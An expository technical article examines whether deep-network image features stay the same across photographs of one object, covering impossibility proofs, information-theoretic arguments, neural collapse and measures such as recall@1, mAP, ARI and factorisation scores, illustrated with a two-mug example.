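# Do deep-network features stay the same across photographs of the same object? The conjecture, its tests and its counterexamples

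## What the conjecture says and what it leaves open

Deep networks for vision turn a photograph into a list of numbers, called its feature vector, and many systems compare photographs by comparing their feature vectors. A common conjecture is that photographs of the same object or scene give nearly the same vector regardless of viewpoint, lighting or camera, while different objects give different vectors. Image search engines and systems that track a car across cameras depend on some version of this.

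Suppose two white mugs from the same maker each have a small star beside the handle, blue on one and green on the other. Someone photographs each mug on a desk and on a lawn, using both a phone and a larger camera in each place, which gives eight pictures. If the conjecture is right, a trained network's feature vectors for these pictures fall into two groups of four, one per mug. But the vectors could instead group the pictures by setting or by camera, which also divide them evenly. A pixel-by-pixel comparison would almost certainly split them into desk and lawn, because wood and grass fill most of the frame and the star takes up very little.

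### From photograph to feature vector

The network, or the part of it that computes the features, is called an encoder. It passes the image through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new set of numbers from the previous set. The numbers at a chosen layer are the feature vector, which many papers call an embedding. Google's SigLIP encoder takes in an image 224 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, or about 150,000 numbers. Its smallest version outputs 768 numbers, according to the model card in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023).

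Researchers can choose which of an encoder's numbers to use as its features. Many current encoders cut the picture into square patches and compute one vector per patch, often with a "class token", an extra vector that can serve as a summary of the whole picture. *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026), a test of thirteen encoders on near-identical objects, uses the class token for Meta's encoders DINOv2 and DINOv3. For MAE, an encoder that learns by filling in hidden parts of images, it averages the patch vectors instead, because MAE's training does not make the class token a summary. A claim about "the features of DINOv2" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the layer and the type of summary.

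Two feature vectors u and v can be compared by the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between them, or by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and it ignores their lengths. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, call cosine distance the most common choice for modern encoders. *Diagnose, Then Correct* (2026) examined an encoder that matches drone photographs of buildings to satellite images. Two drone views of the same building had a mean similarity of 0.82, with some pairs below 0.6, and a drone view and its matching satellite image had a mean of 0.73. A single value such as 0.82 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the features of two different buildings are.

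Encoders come in three broad families, according to what they learn from. Supervised encoders learn to predict class labels that people have attached to images. One example is AlexNet, which started the deep-learning boom in 2012. Self-supervised encoders learn without labels. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that takes ten crops of each image, two large and eight small. Part of the objective rewards the network for giving compatible outputs for crops of the same image. All ten crops come from one photograph, so the method does not pair a photograph of a mug on a desk with one of the same mug on a lawn.

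Image-text encoders learn from pictures with captions. OpenAI's CLIP trained on 400 million such pairs, and SigLIP learns to judge whether each image in a batch matches each caption. Captions are coarse, and "a white mug on a desk" fits many different mugs. In *Are These the Same Apple?*, Kotar, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that encoders like CLIP often do poorly at comparing very similar objects. They suspect this is because people can see differences that they would struggle to put into a caption. They also found that DINOv2's features keep more information about the individual object.

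The self-supervised and image-text families of encoders have since begun to merge. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) keeps the caption training but adds DINO-style objectives for the last fifth of training, so comparing the two families increasingly means comparing particular training recipes. Neither family's training explicitly requires features to stay the same across photographs of an object. Michalkiewicz and colleagues observe that much visual reasoning assumes that a scene's content does not depend on the camera's position, but that encoders such as DINO and CLIP do not explicitly enforce this. If the conjecture holds, it does so as a by-product of training, and the extent to which it holds has to be measured.

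### Three claims under one name

Call anything that changes the photograph but not the object a condition: viewpoint, lighting, camera, background, the processing of the file. Write f for the encoder and x(o, c) for a photograph of object o under condition c. The boldest form of the conjecture is strict invariance:

f(x(o, c)) = f(x(o, c′)) for every object o and all conditions c and c′

Exact equality is a strict requirement for any computation on real photographs. *The Invariance Hypothesis Implies Domain-Specific Regions in Visual Cortex* (Leibo, Liao and colleagues, 2015) gives a looser version for the brain, in which the output may change by at most a small amount ε.

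Strict invariance is easy to achieve and not useful on its own. An encoder that gives every image the same vector is perfectly invariant but cannot tell a mug from a lorry. Approximate invariance, which allows small differences between vectors, is even easier to achieve, because dividing all of an encoder's outputs by a million shrinks every Euclidean distance to almost nothing without changing which images are nearest to which. Leibo and colleagues therefore separately require the output to be unique to each object. The same problem arises in network design, and DINOv3's training objective includes a term that encourages the feature vectors in a batch to spread out.

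Encoders in use are not strictly invariant. The 2026 study *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* compared images with rotated copies of themselves and found that similarity fell as the angle grew in every encoder tested, most steeply in DINOv2. Rotation is a mild change, since the light, camera and background stay the same. The drone photographs are further evidence against strict invariance.

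Relative invariance is the weaker claim that feature vectors differ less between photographs of one object than between photographs of different objects. It can hold on average or for every picture. Kotar and colleagues aim for the stricter reading, in which every other image of the same object should be at least as close to a given image as any image of a different object. An invented example with the mugs, using one camera and therefore four pictures, shows the difference between the two readings.

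| Pair of pictures | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Same mug, different place | 0.80 |
| Different mugs, same place | 0.85 |
| Different mugs, different place | 0.70 |

Pictures of the same mug have an average similarity of 0.80, and pictures of different mugs 0.775, so relative invariance holds on average. But every picture's nearest neighbour shows a different mug. A search using a photograph of the blue-star mug on the desk would return the green-star mug on the desk.

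The third claim is about what a simple classifier can extract. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a frozen feature vector and checks which side of a threshold the sum falls on. In the example, scaling the four vectors to length 1, then adding the two blue-star vectors and subtracting the two green-star vectors, gives a direction that a probe can use as its weights. This direction has a dot product of +0.25 with each blue-star picture and −0.25 with each green-star picture, whether the mug stands on wood or grass. A probe with a threshold of 0 therefore identifies the mug correctly in all four pictures, even though each picture's nearest neighbour shows the other mug. Moving a mug from wood to grass shifts its vector at right angles to this direction. An arrangement like this, in which conditions move the feature vector only along directions that don't carry identity, is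 called a factorised code.

However, a probe's success on the photographs used to train it is weak evidence. With 768 numbers per picture, a linear classifier can split 769 pictures in general position into any two groups, even random ones. It is more informative to test whether the probe can identify the right mug in new photographs, ideally taken under conditions missing from its training.

If an encoder mapped all photographs of an object to a single point, with a different point for each object, the weaker claims would follow. Distances within an object would be zero, and choosing the nearest point, which is a linear rule, would identify the object. The weaker claims do not imply such a mapping, so a successful probe does not establish "invariant features", although people most often reason in that direction.

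### Flattening or collapsing

Part of the confusion dates back to neuroscience, where the idea developed with two different goals. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, pictured the activity of a population of neurons as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. As a face turns or moves, the point travels over a curved surface called the face's manifold. At the retina, the manifolds of two faces are tangled like two sheets of crumpled paper. They never cross, so the information needed to tell the faces apart is present, but no flat plane can separate them. DiCarlo and Cox proposed that the visual system transforms the image in stages until a plane can. They cited recordings of about 200 neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, from which linear classifiers could read an object's category despite changes in position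 and size. The same classifiers failed on a simulated early stage with the same number of neurons.

DiCarlo and Cox also simulated two ways to untangle the manifolds. In one, every neuron responds to identity and ignores pose, so each manifold collapses to a point. In the other, each neuron tolerates changes only partly, and the manifolds become flat sheets lying side by side. A plane can separate the faces in both cases, but only the sheets preserve information about pose. DiCarlo and Cox, whose paper is the best-known statement of the untangling idea, favour the sheets and argue that strict invariance of single neurons is not the goal.

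The problem mattered to engineers too, because a method could score well on ordinary photographs and still cope poorly with changes in position, size and pose. Shortly before deep networks became the standard approach, *Comparing State-of-the-Art Visual Features on Invariant Object Recognition Tasks*, by Pinto, Barhomi and colleagues, tested five leading methods on rendered cars and planes, varying these three properties by increasing amounts. All five had beaten raw pixels on a standard photograph collection, but on the rendered images several did worse than a crude model of early visual cortex, and some did worse than raw pixels.

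Leibo and colleagues returned to the goal of collapsing all images of an object into one output. Their invariance hypothesis holds that the visual pathway computes an output that is unique to each object and unchanged by transformations that preserve its identity. They concede that perfect invariance to viewpoint cannot be achieved from a single flat image, but expect approximate invariance from experience with objects of similar shape. Ho, Morgado and colleagues (2019) applied the same ideal to deep learning in *PIEs*, proposing that an encoder should map all images of an object to a single point, whatever the viewpoint or lighting. They add that this is hard to learn from datasets such as ImageNet, which contain many different objects per class rather than many views of each object.

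### Which object, and which changes

An "object" here is an individual thing, such as one particular mug, while a category is a class, such as mugs. Recognizing objects and recognizing categories can place conflicting demands on an encoder. Training on class labels rewards a network for treating all mugs alike, and Ho and colleagues point out that such a network can intertwine the views of different objects within a class. Its vectors may separate mugs from bowls flawlessly and still be useless for telling one mug from another. Leibo and colleagues note that in many tasks that involve telling individuals apart, one individual's appearance varies considerably more than appearance differs between individuals, as in the table above.

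Any score for invariance depends on how the test defines "the same object". *ILIAS* (Kordopatis-Zilos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025), a large test of image search, puts all indistinguishable objects into one class, so two new blue-star mugs would count as one object. Some other test collections allow small variations, such as a change of colour. Under that rule the blue-star and green-star mugs could also count as one object, and an encoder that placed them together would be right, whereas under the stricter rule it would be wrong.

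Changes in conditions also need to be distinguished from changes in the object. *How Does the Brain Solve Visual Object Recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) lists position, distance, pose, lighting and surrounding clutter as changes that preserve identity, and treats changes of shape in bodies and faces as a further complication. A chip in the rim changes the mug itself, so an encoder that registers the chip does not violate invariance. Coffee in the mug is a less clear case. It changes how the inside of the mug looks, and whether it counts as part of the object or the scene depends on what the user wants to find.

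Some photographs don't show the detail that distinguishes two objects. If both mugs are turned so that the stars face away, the two pictures may be identical, and then no encoder can separate them. This limit belongs with the proofs about views and lighting. ILIAS partly avoids this problem by treating two images as a match only if their views overlap.

### What depends on the answer

The three claims matter to different users. *Visual Product Search Benchmark* (2026), from the visual-search company nyris, defines its task as finding images of the same physical object rather than the same kind of object. It argues for searching by similarity because a classifier with one output per object is impractical when the stock of objects is huge and keeps changing. Such a search engine ranks by distance, so it needs relative invariance to hold for each picture. A factorised code that only a trained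 probe can read helps little until someone turns the probe into a better measure of distance.

Re-identification, the task of judging whether two photographs show the same person or vehicle, can require more than correct ranking within each search. A system that must answer yes or no needs a single cut-off that works for all the people or vehicles it compares, and correct ranking does not guarantee that such a cut-off exists.

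Most current robot control programs rely on vision, as *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) notes, and a robot fetching a particular mug has to know both which mug it is and where the handle points. A strictly invariant feature vector would discard the handle's direction. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) aimed to produce features that work across tasks without further training. For an encoder meant for that purpose, the flat sheets seem a better target than the single point.

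## What can be proved about views, lighting and training

An encoder that must handle every conceivable object cannot map all photographs of an object to a single point and still tell objects apart. Vision researchers established this around 1990 while searching for "invariants", quantities that a program could compute from one image and that would be the same from any viewpoint. *View variation of point-set and line-segment features* (Burns, Weiss and Riseman, 1993) shows that no such quantity exists for general sets of points in space, except a function that gives every image the same value. This result holds for any number of points, under true perspective and two simpler camera models.

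### Turning a mug into a lorry

Moses and Ullman's *Limitations of Non Model-Based Recognition Schemes* (1992) gives a short proof for one of the simpler camera models. In the proof, an object is a finite set of points in space, and an image is the pattern the points make when projected along parallel lines onto a plane. Suppose a single function gives the same value for all images of the same object, whatever the object.

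1. If two objects have even one image in common, the function must give the same value for all images of both.
2. Two objects that differ in only one point always have an image in common. Seen along the line that joins the two positions of that point, the two positions land on the same spot, and all the other points are identical anyway.
3. Swapping points one at a time turns any object into any other with the same number of points. A mug made of 1,000 points becomes a lorry made of 1,000 points after 1,000 swaps. Each swap leaves the value unchanged, so the mug and the lorry have the same value.
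4. The numbers of points don't have to match. An object seen along the line through two of its points shows one point fewer, so it shares an image with a smaller object.

Every image therefore gets the same value. This holds even though the mug and the lorry may have no image in common, because each object in the chain between them shares an image with the next.

Moses and Ullman also considered functions that give wrong values from some directions. Such a function is still constant if these directions make up less than about 14% of all directions for an object or any of its close neighbours. Letting an object's values vary within a narrow range, as in the looser, ε version of strict invariance, doesn't help much either. If the ranges of different objects don't overlap, a simple threshold turns the function into an exactly invariant one, which the proof rules out. If they do overlap, the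 images in the overlap count as errors, and the 14% result applies.

The proof treats an object as a set of points that never hide one another. Moses and Ullman note that it does not directly cover functions of contours or surfaces, unless the function treats those as sets of points too.

### One surface, two pictures

The points in that proof also have no brightness. If each point kept a fixed brightness from every angle, the set of brightnesses would itself be an invariant. Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs proved in *In Search of Illumination Invariants* that changes in lighting remove this invariant, even when the camera is fixed and the objects are restricted to matte surfaces. For any two pictures, such as one of a mug and one of a lorry, there is a single matte surface that looks like the first under one light and like the second under another.

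The brightness of a matte surface depends on its reflectance ρ (the share of light it reflects) and on the angle at which light strikes it. Let h(x, y) be the height of the surface towards the camera, and n = (−∂h/∂x, −∂h/∂y, 1) a vector at right angles to it. Under distant lights s and l, the two pictures I and J are

I = ρ (s·n)/‖n‖  and  J = ρ (l·n)/‖n‖

Dividing one equation by the other removes the reflectance and leaves an equation for the shape alone: I (l·n) = J (s·n). The simplest case has s shining from the right, (1, 0, 0), and l from the camera, (0, 0, 1). The equation then becomes

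∂h/∂x = −I/J

So the two pictures determine the slope at every point. If we choose a height at the left edge of each row, we can follow the slope across to get the whole surface, and then use either picture to get the reflectance. Where the mug picture has brightness 0.3 and the lorry picture 0.6, the surface drops half a unit for each unit to the right. If it is level in the other direction, its reflectance there is about 0.67. Both pictures have positive brightness everywhere, so every row slopes down towards the right-hand light and no part of the surface shades another.

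A function that ignores lighting must therefore give every picture the same value, including those of the mug and the lorry. Chen and colleagues prove a stronger theorem, in which the two lights are fixed in advance, subject to a mild condition on their directions. They fixed the lights because some researchers believe that people can judge where the light in a picture comes from. The theorem shows that even this knowledge would not settle whether two pictures show the same object. Light that bounces between parts of the surface complicates the equations, but the result still holds for continuous functions, because a dark enough surface makes the bounced light negligible.

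Their pictures have a single brightness at each point, and adding colour partly solves the problem. Under white light, a matte green star reflects the same ratio of green to blue light wherever the lamp stands. The ratio changes when the colour of the light changes, such as from a desk lamp to daylight.

### What escapes the proofs

Both proofs depend on objects that nobody is likely to photograph: something halfway between a mug and a lorry, and a relief painted to pass for either. Ruling out such objects sometimes makes invariants possible again. Moses and Ullman's example is the class of mirror-symmetric objects. When a symmetric object turns, the horizontal gaps between its matching left and right points all shrink by the same factor. If the outer corners of a person's eyes are 90 mm apart and the corners of the mouth 50 mm, turning the head by 60 degrees reduces the gaps to 45 and 25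 mm in the image, but their ratio stays at 1.8. An invariant for symmetric objects can use only these ratios, so two faces with the same ratios and noses of different lengths would get the same value.

Similarity between objects does not help the way symmetry does. Moses and Ullman considered all objects close to some prototype, as faces are close to an average face, and found that only constant functions are invariant over that class. The chain of swaps between two objects can pass through the prototype, with no object along the way further from the prototype than the two being compared. This result is discouraging for telling apart two mugs whose handles differ slightly.

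Objects are much easier to identify when the collection is finite. *When is it Possible to Identify 3D Objects From Single Images* (Basri and Moses, 1999) uses a camera model in which two objects count as the same if stretching or shearing turns one into the other. Two different objects then share at most one view. A thousand objects form 499,500 pairs, so at most 499,500 of their infinitely many views are ambiguous. Some function identifies every object in the collection from any other view. Since any test of an encoder uses finitely many objects, these theorems cannot rule out an almost perfect score. Near an ambiguous view, though, the two objects still look nearly alike, so in practice a little noise could make them hard to tell apart.

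However, the function may have to change with the collection. Moses and Ullman conclude that a system for arbitrary objects must be "model-based", meaning that its recognition function depends on the objects it has to recognise. A network that a shop retrains on its own stock is model-based in this sense. If the shop instead uses a frozen encoder, whose function stays the same whatever arrives, it has to rely on real objects being less varied than the ones in the proof.

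Restricting the camera's motion can also make invariants possible. In *View Invariants for Three-Dimensional Points with Constrained Observer Motion* (2023), McKee, Derksen and Christian proved that points in general position have invariants only if the camera moves along a straight line. For example, a tree seen from a train on a straight track appears to slide backwards, but the plane through the track and the tree does not move, so its angle is an invariant. Three camera positions that are not in line are enough to rule out any invariant. Flat objects are an exception. McKee and colleagues cite an earlier result that d points on a plane have 2d − 8 invariants even for an uncalibrated camera in any position, so a poster with five marked points has two.

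Another approach is to give up exact invariance. Chen and colleagues looked for a measurement that usually changes little with the lighting, and chose the direction in which brightness changes fastest at a point. On a flat painted surface, this direction depends only on the paint. On the plain side of a mug, brightness changes around the mug but never along its height, wherever the light is. They tested the idea by photographing 20 objects under each of 64 flashes mounted on a dome. Across more than 20 million samples from the 1,280 images, the most common difference in direction between two photographs of the same point was zero. This is relative invariance of a simple hand-designed feature, which does not conflict with the impossibility proof.

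In *Steps Toward a Theory of Visual Information*, Soatto (2008) argues that exact invariance is the wrong goal. A feature that ignores all changes of viewpoint also ignores shape, and Soatto sees no point in demanding invariance to lighting that will never occur. He prefers features that are insensitive to common conditions, even if they lead to mistakes in rare ones. These mistakes are occasional illusions, such as taking a flat painting on a road for a girl picking up a ball. This seems reasonable for most uses of an encoder, but any measured invariance then depends on which conditions are common in the training photographs.

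Even without an invariant, the images of an object may form a simple set. *Generalizing invariants for 3-D to 2-D matching* (1994) proposes looking for the lowest-dimensional set that contains all of an object's images, ideally a single point. The flat sheets that DiCarlo and Cox preferred are a similar compromise.

### Why training might produce invariance

Even so, a network might learn features that stay the same for the objects and conditions it encounters, and information theory gives a reason to expect this. Let X be the photograph, Y what the network has to predict, and W the feature vector. W is sufficient if, once W is known, X gives no further information about Y. A sufficient W is minimal if every other sufficient vector determines it, so it contains no unnecessary information.

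Soatto and Chiuso (2014), in *Visual Representations*, define an optimal representation as a minimal sufficient one that is also invariant to nuisances, meaning anything that affects the image but is irrelevant to the task. Domb (2026), in *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal*, derives the invariance from the other two properties, mostly by assembling older results. The encoder in this analysis solves

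minimise I(X; W) subject to I(X; Y | W) ≤ δ

The first term is how much information the vector carries about the photograph. The second is how much useful information about Y the vector has lost, and δ is the largest acceptable loss. Information about the lighting increases the first term. If it doesn't help predict Y, it doesn't reduce the second, so the best encoder leaves it out.

With δ = 0 the solution is W\* = p(Y | X), the list of probabilities of the possible answers given the photograph. Any relabelling that keeps distinct lists distinct works equally well. Two photographs get the same vector exactly when their probabilities are the same, so a change to the photograph that doesn't affect the probabilities leaves the vector unchanged. With δ above 0 the best encoder is generally random, but its output depends on the photograph only through those probabilities, so the invariance still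 holds.

The earlier example had eight photographs of the blue-star and green-star mugs, with each mug shown on a desk and on a lawn by two cameras. If every photograph is equally likely and shows the answer clearly, the best code depends entirely on the question.

| What the network has to predict | Groups of photographs with the same vector | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Which mug | Two, one per mug | 1 bit |
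| Desk or lawn | Two, one per place | 1 bit |
| Mug or bowl | One, containing all eight | 0 bits |
| Which photograph | Eight | 3 bits |

Invariance therefore depends on what the network is trained to predict. Training it to tell a desk from a lawn would give features that ignore the object and follow the background, and those features would be perfectly invariant for that task.

For an image-text encoder, the ideal vector for the caption "a white mug on a desk" keeps the setting but drops the star that distinguishes the mugs. In self-supervised training like DINOv3's, the target comes from another crop of the same photograph. The crops usually share the same light and camera, so information about both is useful for the prediction. An optimal encoder would have reason to keep that information, unless the training also alters the colours or sharpness of the crops.

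Even with object identity as the target, the ideal encoder is not invariant to every change of view. If the blue-star mug turns until its star is hidden, the photograph fits both mugs equally well. The encoder therefore gives it the vector (0.5, 0.5), where a photograph that settled the question would get (1, 0) for one mug or (0, 1) for the other. The guarantee covers only changes that preserve the evidence of which object is shown, and turning an object often alters that evidence.

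A more serious gap lies between the ideal encoder and a trained one. Good prediction requires only sufficiency. Domb shows that any further information about the photograph can be added to W\* without making its predictions worse, so a network that names every mug correctly may still record the lighting in its features. Only pressure to compress removes this extra information, and ordinary training does not usually include an explicit term for it. Self-supervised training even includes some pressure to keep it. Domb defends a term that spreads the feature vectors into an even, round cloud, arguing that nobody yet knows which differences a later task will need.

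Soatto and Chiuso think features can be made invariant without becoming less able to tell things apart, though engineers often worry that they can't. Some methods do lose information. Averaging a picture over all rotations about its centre makes it invariant to rotation but turns it into concentric circles, which destroys most of its content. Another method compares the photograph with each candidate scene under every possible value of the nuisance and keeps the best match for each candidate. The result is invariant, because the nuisance in the photograph only changes which value matches best, and it loses nothing that the task needs. The difficulty is that there are infinitely many values to try. Soatto and Chiuso show that trying a sample of them resembles max-pooling, a step in many convolutional networks that keeps the largest of several neighbouring responses.

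Built-in pooling works best when the change has the same effect on every image, as shifting or enlarging the picture does. The effect of turning an object away from the camera depends on its shape, and Soatto and Chiuso point out that a single training image does not reveal that shape. Pooling therefore explains tolerance to position better than tolerance to viewpoint, which a network would have to learn from examples.

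### Neural collapse

Training on class labels can produce something close to the single point. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse During the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training*, tested three families of network on seven standard image collections, and kept training the networks after they labelled almost every training image correctly. In the last layer before the classification step, the feature vectors of each class drew together around the class average until the spread within classes was tiny compared with the spread between them. The class averages also moved towards equal distances from one another, like the corners of an equilateral triangle when there are three classes. By the end, the network in effect assigned each image to the class with the nearest average.

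Domb's analysis implies the merging within classes when labels are certain. Every photograph of a mug has probability 1 for "mug" and 0 for everything else, so all of them get the same W\*. This is strict invariance to viewpoint, lighting and camera, and at first sight it strongly supports the conjecture.

But the blue-star and green-star mugs have the same label, so collapse brings their features to the same point, just as it does for photographs of one mug. A search for one particular mug depends on whether the features of the two mugs differ more than those of photographs of one mug just before both differences vanish, and collapse does not determine this. Collapse would support the conjecture directly only if every individual object had its own label, as people do in many face-recognition datasets.

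Neural collapse also occurs mainly on the training images. If a network's features for new images fully collapsed, each to the average of its own class, the network would never misclassify a new image. Real classifiers do, so their collapse on new images must be incomplete. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, tested this and found that collapse often occurs on the training set but not on the test set. In some of their experiments, longer training also made the features worse for a different task.

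In *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, Galanti, György and Hutter reached the more favourable conclusion that the clustering carries over to new images and even to classes missing from the training data. The two results are compatible if features on new images cluster more tightly without ever converging. Tighter clusters would be evidence for relative invariance between classes, but testing invariance for individual objects requires comparing features across photographs of the same object.

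## How to measure variation within and between objects

A test of the conjecture needs photographs in which the object and the condition vary independently. If the blue-star mug appeared only on the desk and the green-star mug only on the lawn, nobody could tell whether a difference between their feature vectors came from the mug or the place. The simplest solution is to photograph every object under every condition, which statisticians call a fully crossed design. Aubry and Russell (2015) rendered their images by computer in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, partly because photographing many objects this way is difficult and costly.

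Suppose an encoder gives only two numbers per picture. Call the blue-star mug A and the green-star mug B, and let their feature vectors be as follows.

| | Desk | Lawn |
|---|---|---|
| Mug A | (1, 2) | (1, −2) |
| Mug B | (−1, 2) | (−1, −2) |

The first number depends only on the mug, and the second depends only on the place. Even with features this simple, the common measures of invariance give completely different results.

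### Splitting the variance

Write z(o, c) for the feature vector of object o under condition c, z̄(o) for the average vector of object o, and z̄ for the average of all the vectors. Then

within-object variance: W = mean over all photographs of ‖z(o, c) − z̄(o)‖²

between-object variance: B = mean over all objects of ‖z̄(o) − z̄‖²

share due to identity = B / (B + W)

When every object has the same number of photographs, B + W is the total variance. Mug A's average is (1, 0), mug B's is (−1, 0), and the overall average is (0, 0). Each mug's average lies 1 unit from the overall average, so B = 1² = 1. Each picture lies 2 units from its mug's average, so W = 2² = 4. Identity therefore explains 1/5, or 20%, of the total variance. Relative invariance fails here even on average, since the mean squared distance is 16 between pictures of the same mug and 12 between pictures of different mugs.

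With O objects and N photographs in total, shuffling the object labels at random gives an expected share of (O − 1)/(N − 1). This is 33% for the mugs and 25% for 180 objects with four photographs each. A share of 20% is below both values, so in either case it would not be evidence that the features carry identity. Any reported share needs this baseline, especially when there are few photographs per object.

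A crossed design also lets researchers divide the within-object variance among factors. For each factor, such as viewpoint, Aubry and Russell average the vectors over everything else and compute the variance of these averages. The remaining variance is the residual. For the mugs, the desk average is (0, 2) and the lawn average is (0, −2), so place explains 4 units, or 80%, and the residual is zero.

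A residual appears when a condition affects different objects differently. Suppose we swap mug B's two vectors, so that moving from desk to lawn lowers the second number for A but raises it for B. The desk and lawn averages are then both (0, 0). Identity still explains 20% of the variation, the place explains none, and the residual is 80%. Each mug's vectors are as far apart as before, but the place no longer has a consistent effect to subtract.

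### Ranking, clustering and margins

Recall@1 is the share of query pictures whose nearest neighbour shows the same object. The picture of mug A on the desk is 2 units from the picture of mug B on the desk, 4 from mug A on the lawn and about 4.5 from mug B on the lawn, so its nearest neighbour shows the wrong mug. The same is true of the other three pictures, so recall@1 is 0.

The name "recall" is misleading, because in most of information retrieval it means the share of all correct items that a search finds. *STIR* (2023), a paper on image search, notes that work on learned distances often reports a recall@1 near 100% even when each query has several correct answers, which would be impossible under the usual meaning. The figure is a hit rate, and *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning* (2020) defines recall@k this way, counting a query as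 a success if at least one of its k nearest neighbours is correct.

Recall@1 ignores everything after the top result. If a mug has five other photographs, a search that ranks all five first and a search that ranks one of them first, followed by four photographs of other objects, both score 100%. Mean average precision (mAP) distinguishes the two. For each query, we go down the ranked list and, at each correct photograph, record the share of results so far that are correct. The average of these shares is the query's average precision, and mAP is the mean over queries. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) recommends a stricter version, MAP@R, in which a correct photograph counts as zero if it falls outside the first R results, where R is the total number of correct photographs. Under MAP@R, the two searches score 100% and 20%.

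In the mug example, every query has one correct match, which ranks second in the list, so mAP is 50%. This is lower than the 61% that three candidates in random order would give on average.

Clustering tests whether the vectors fall into groups by object without any query. K-means, a standard method, divides vectors into K groups so that each vector is close to its group's average. With K = 2, the tightest grouping of the mug pictures is desk against lawn. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares this grouping with the correct one by counting pairs of pictures:

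ARI = (n − e) / (m − e)

Here n is the number of pairs that both groupings put together, and e is the number expected by chance. The maximum, m, is the number of pairs each grouping puts together, averaged over the two groupings. Each grouping puts together two of the six possible pairs, but not the same two, so n = 0, e = 2 × 2/6 ≈ 0.67 and m = 2. The ARI is −0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kotar and colleagues use the same test, with K = 2, on photographs of pairs of similar objects. A low ARI means only that identity is not the most prominent division among the vectors.

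A triplet margin puts the object and its surroundings in direct competition. Cvejic, Abdal and colleagues (2026), in *NearID*, compare two pictures p and q of one object against different backgrounds with a picture n of a similar object against the same background as p:

margin = s(p, q) − s(p, n)

where s is cosine similarity. A positive margin means that sharing an object raises the similarity more than sharing a background. For mug A on the desk, the similarity is −0.6 to mug A on the lawn and 0.6 to mug B on the desk, so the margin is −1.2.

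Cvejic and colleagues report pairwise accuracy, the share of margins that are positive, and sample success rate, the share of objects whose margins are all positive. Their collection has 19,386 objects. They made the similar objects, or distractors, by using image generators to replace the object and keep the background.

| Encoder | Pairwise accuracy | Sample success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 20.9% | 10.3% |
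| DINOv2 | 34.6% | 20.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | 48.8% | 30.7% |

Random similarities would give a pairwise accuracy of 50%. CLIP and DINOv2 score well below this, so a shared background usually increases their similarity more than a shared object does. The images are synthetic, so the exact figures may differ for photographs.

Suppose the first number of every mug vector were three times as large, so that mug A on the desk became (3, 2). The features would contain the same information, but every measure based on distance or angle would change.

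| Measure | Original | First number tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Between-object variance | 1 of 5 units | 9 of 13 units |
| Share due to identity | 20% | 69% |
| Recall@1 | 0% | 100% |
| Mean average precision | 50% | 100% |
| Adjusted Rand index | −0.5 | 1 |
| Triplet margin | −1.2 | +0.77 |

The pictures of each mug are still 4 units apart, so the features are no closer to strict invariance in absolute terms. Only the distance between the mugs has changed. A search engine that can rescale its encoder's features may therefore work well even if the raw features fail the test.

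### Linear probes and factorised codes

A linear probe can identify the mug in all four pictures without any stretching, by testing whether the first number is positive. Another probe can tell desk from lawn in all four by testing the second number, which proves that the features are not strictly invariant to the place. If a probe for the condition fails, however, the information may still be present in a form that a linear rule cannot detect. For instance, after the earlier swap of mug B's vectors, no linear probe can tell desk from lawn, although the vectors still differ.

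An identity probe needs testing under new conditions, and a condition probe needs testing on new objects. How well the identity probe works under a new condition depends on the direction in which the condition moves the features. Suppose the two mugs' averages stay at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the place still shifts each picture's vector by 2 units either way, but in a different direction. If the shift is at 45 degrees to the line between the mugs, the vectors are roughly (2.4, 1.4) and (−0.4, −1.4) for mug A, and (0.4, 1.4) and (−2.4, −1.4) for mug B. If the shift is along the line, they are (3, 0) and (−1, 0) for A, and (1, 0) and (−3, 0) for B.

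| Angle between the effects of place and mug | 90° | 45° | 0° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share due to identity | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Recall@1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Can a probe separate the mugs in all four pictures? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accuracy on the lawn of a probe trained on the desk | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The identity share and recall@1 are the same in all three cases, but a probe trained on the desk photographs works on the lawn photographs only at 90 degrees. At 45 degrees a suitable probe exists, but the desk photographs alone are not enough to find it. The desk-trained probe's cut-off is halfway between the two desk photographs, and both lawn photographs fall on mug B's side.

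At 90 degrees the place does not disturb identity, so this is a factorised code. Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, turn factorisation into a score and measure it separately from invariance. They begin with 100 base images of objects on backgrounds. For each base image they make ten versions that differ only in one parameter p, such as the background. Then

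invariance to p = 1 − V(p) / V(all)

factorisation of p = 1 − V(p, in the others' subspace) / V(p)

V(p) is the variance that parameter p causes, averaged over the base images, and V(all) is the variance that all the parameters cause together. Averaging the ten versions of each base image removes most of p's effect, leaving mainly the effects of the other parameters. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the directions in which these averages vary most, and the top directions that together cover 90% of the variance form the other parameters' subspace. Factorisation is the fraction of p's variance that falls outside this subspace.

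For the mugs, with p as the place, invariance is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2 at all three angles. Factorisation is 1 at 90 degrees, 0.5 at 45 degrees and 0 when the directions coincide. Tripling the first number in the original example raises invariance to 0.69 and leaves factorisation at 1. Invariance therefore measures how far a condition moves the features, while factorisation measures whether the movement interferes with identity.

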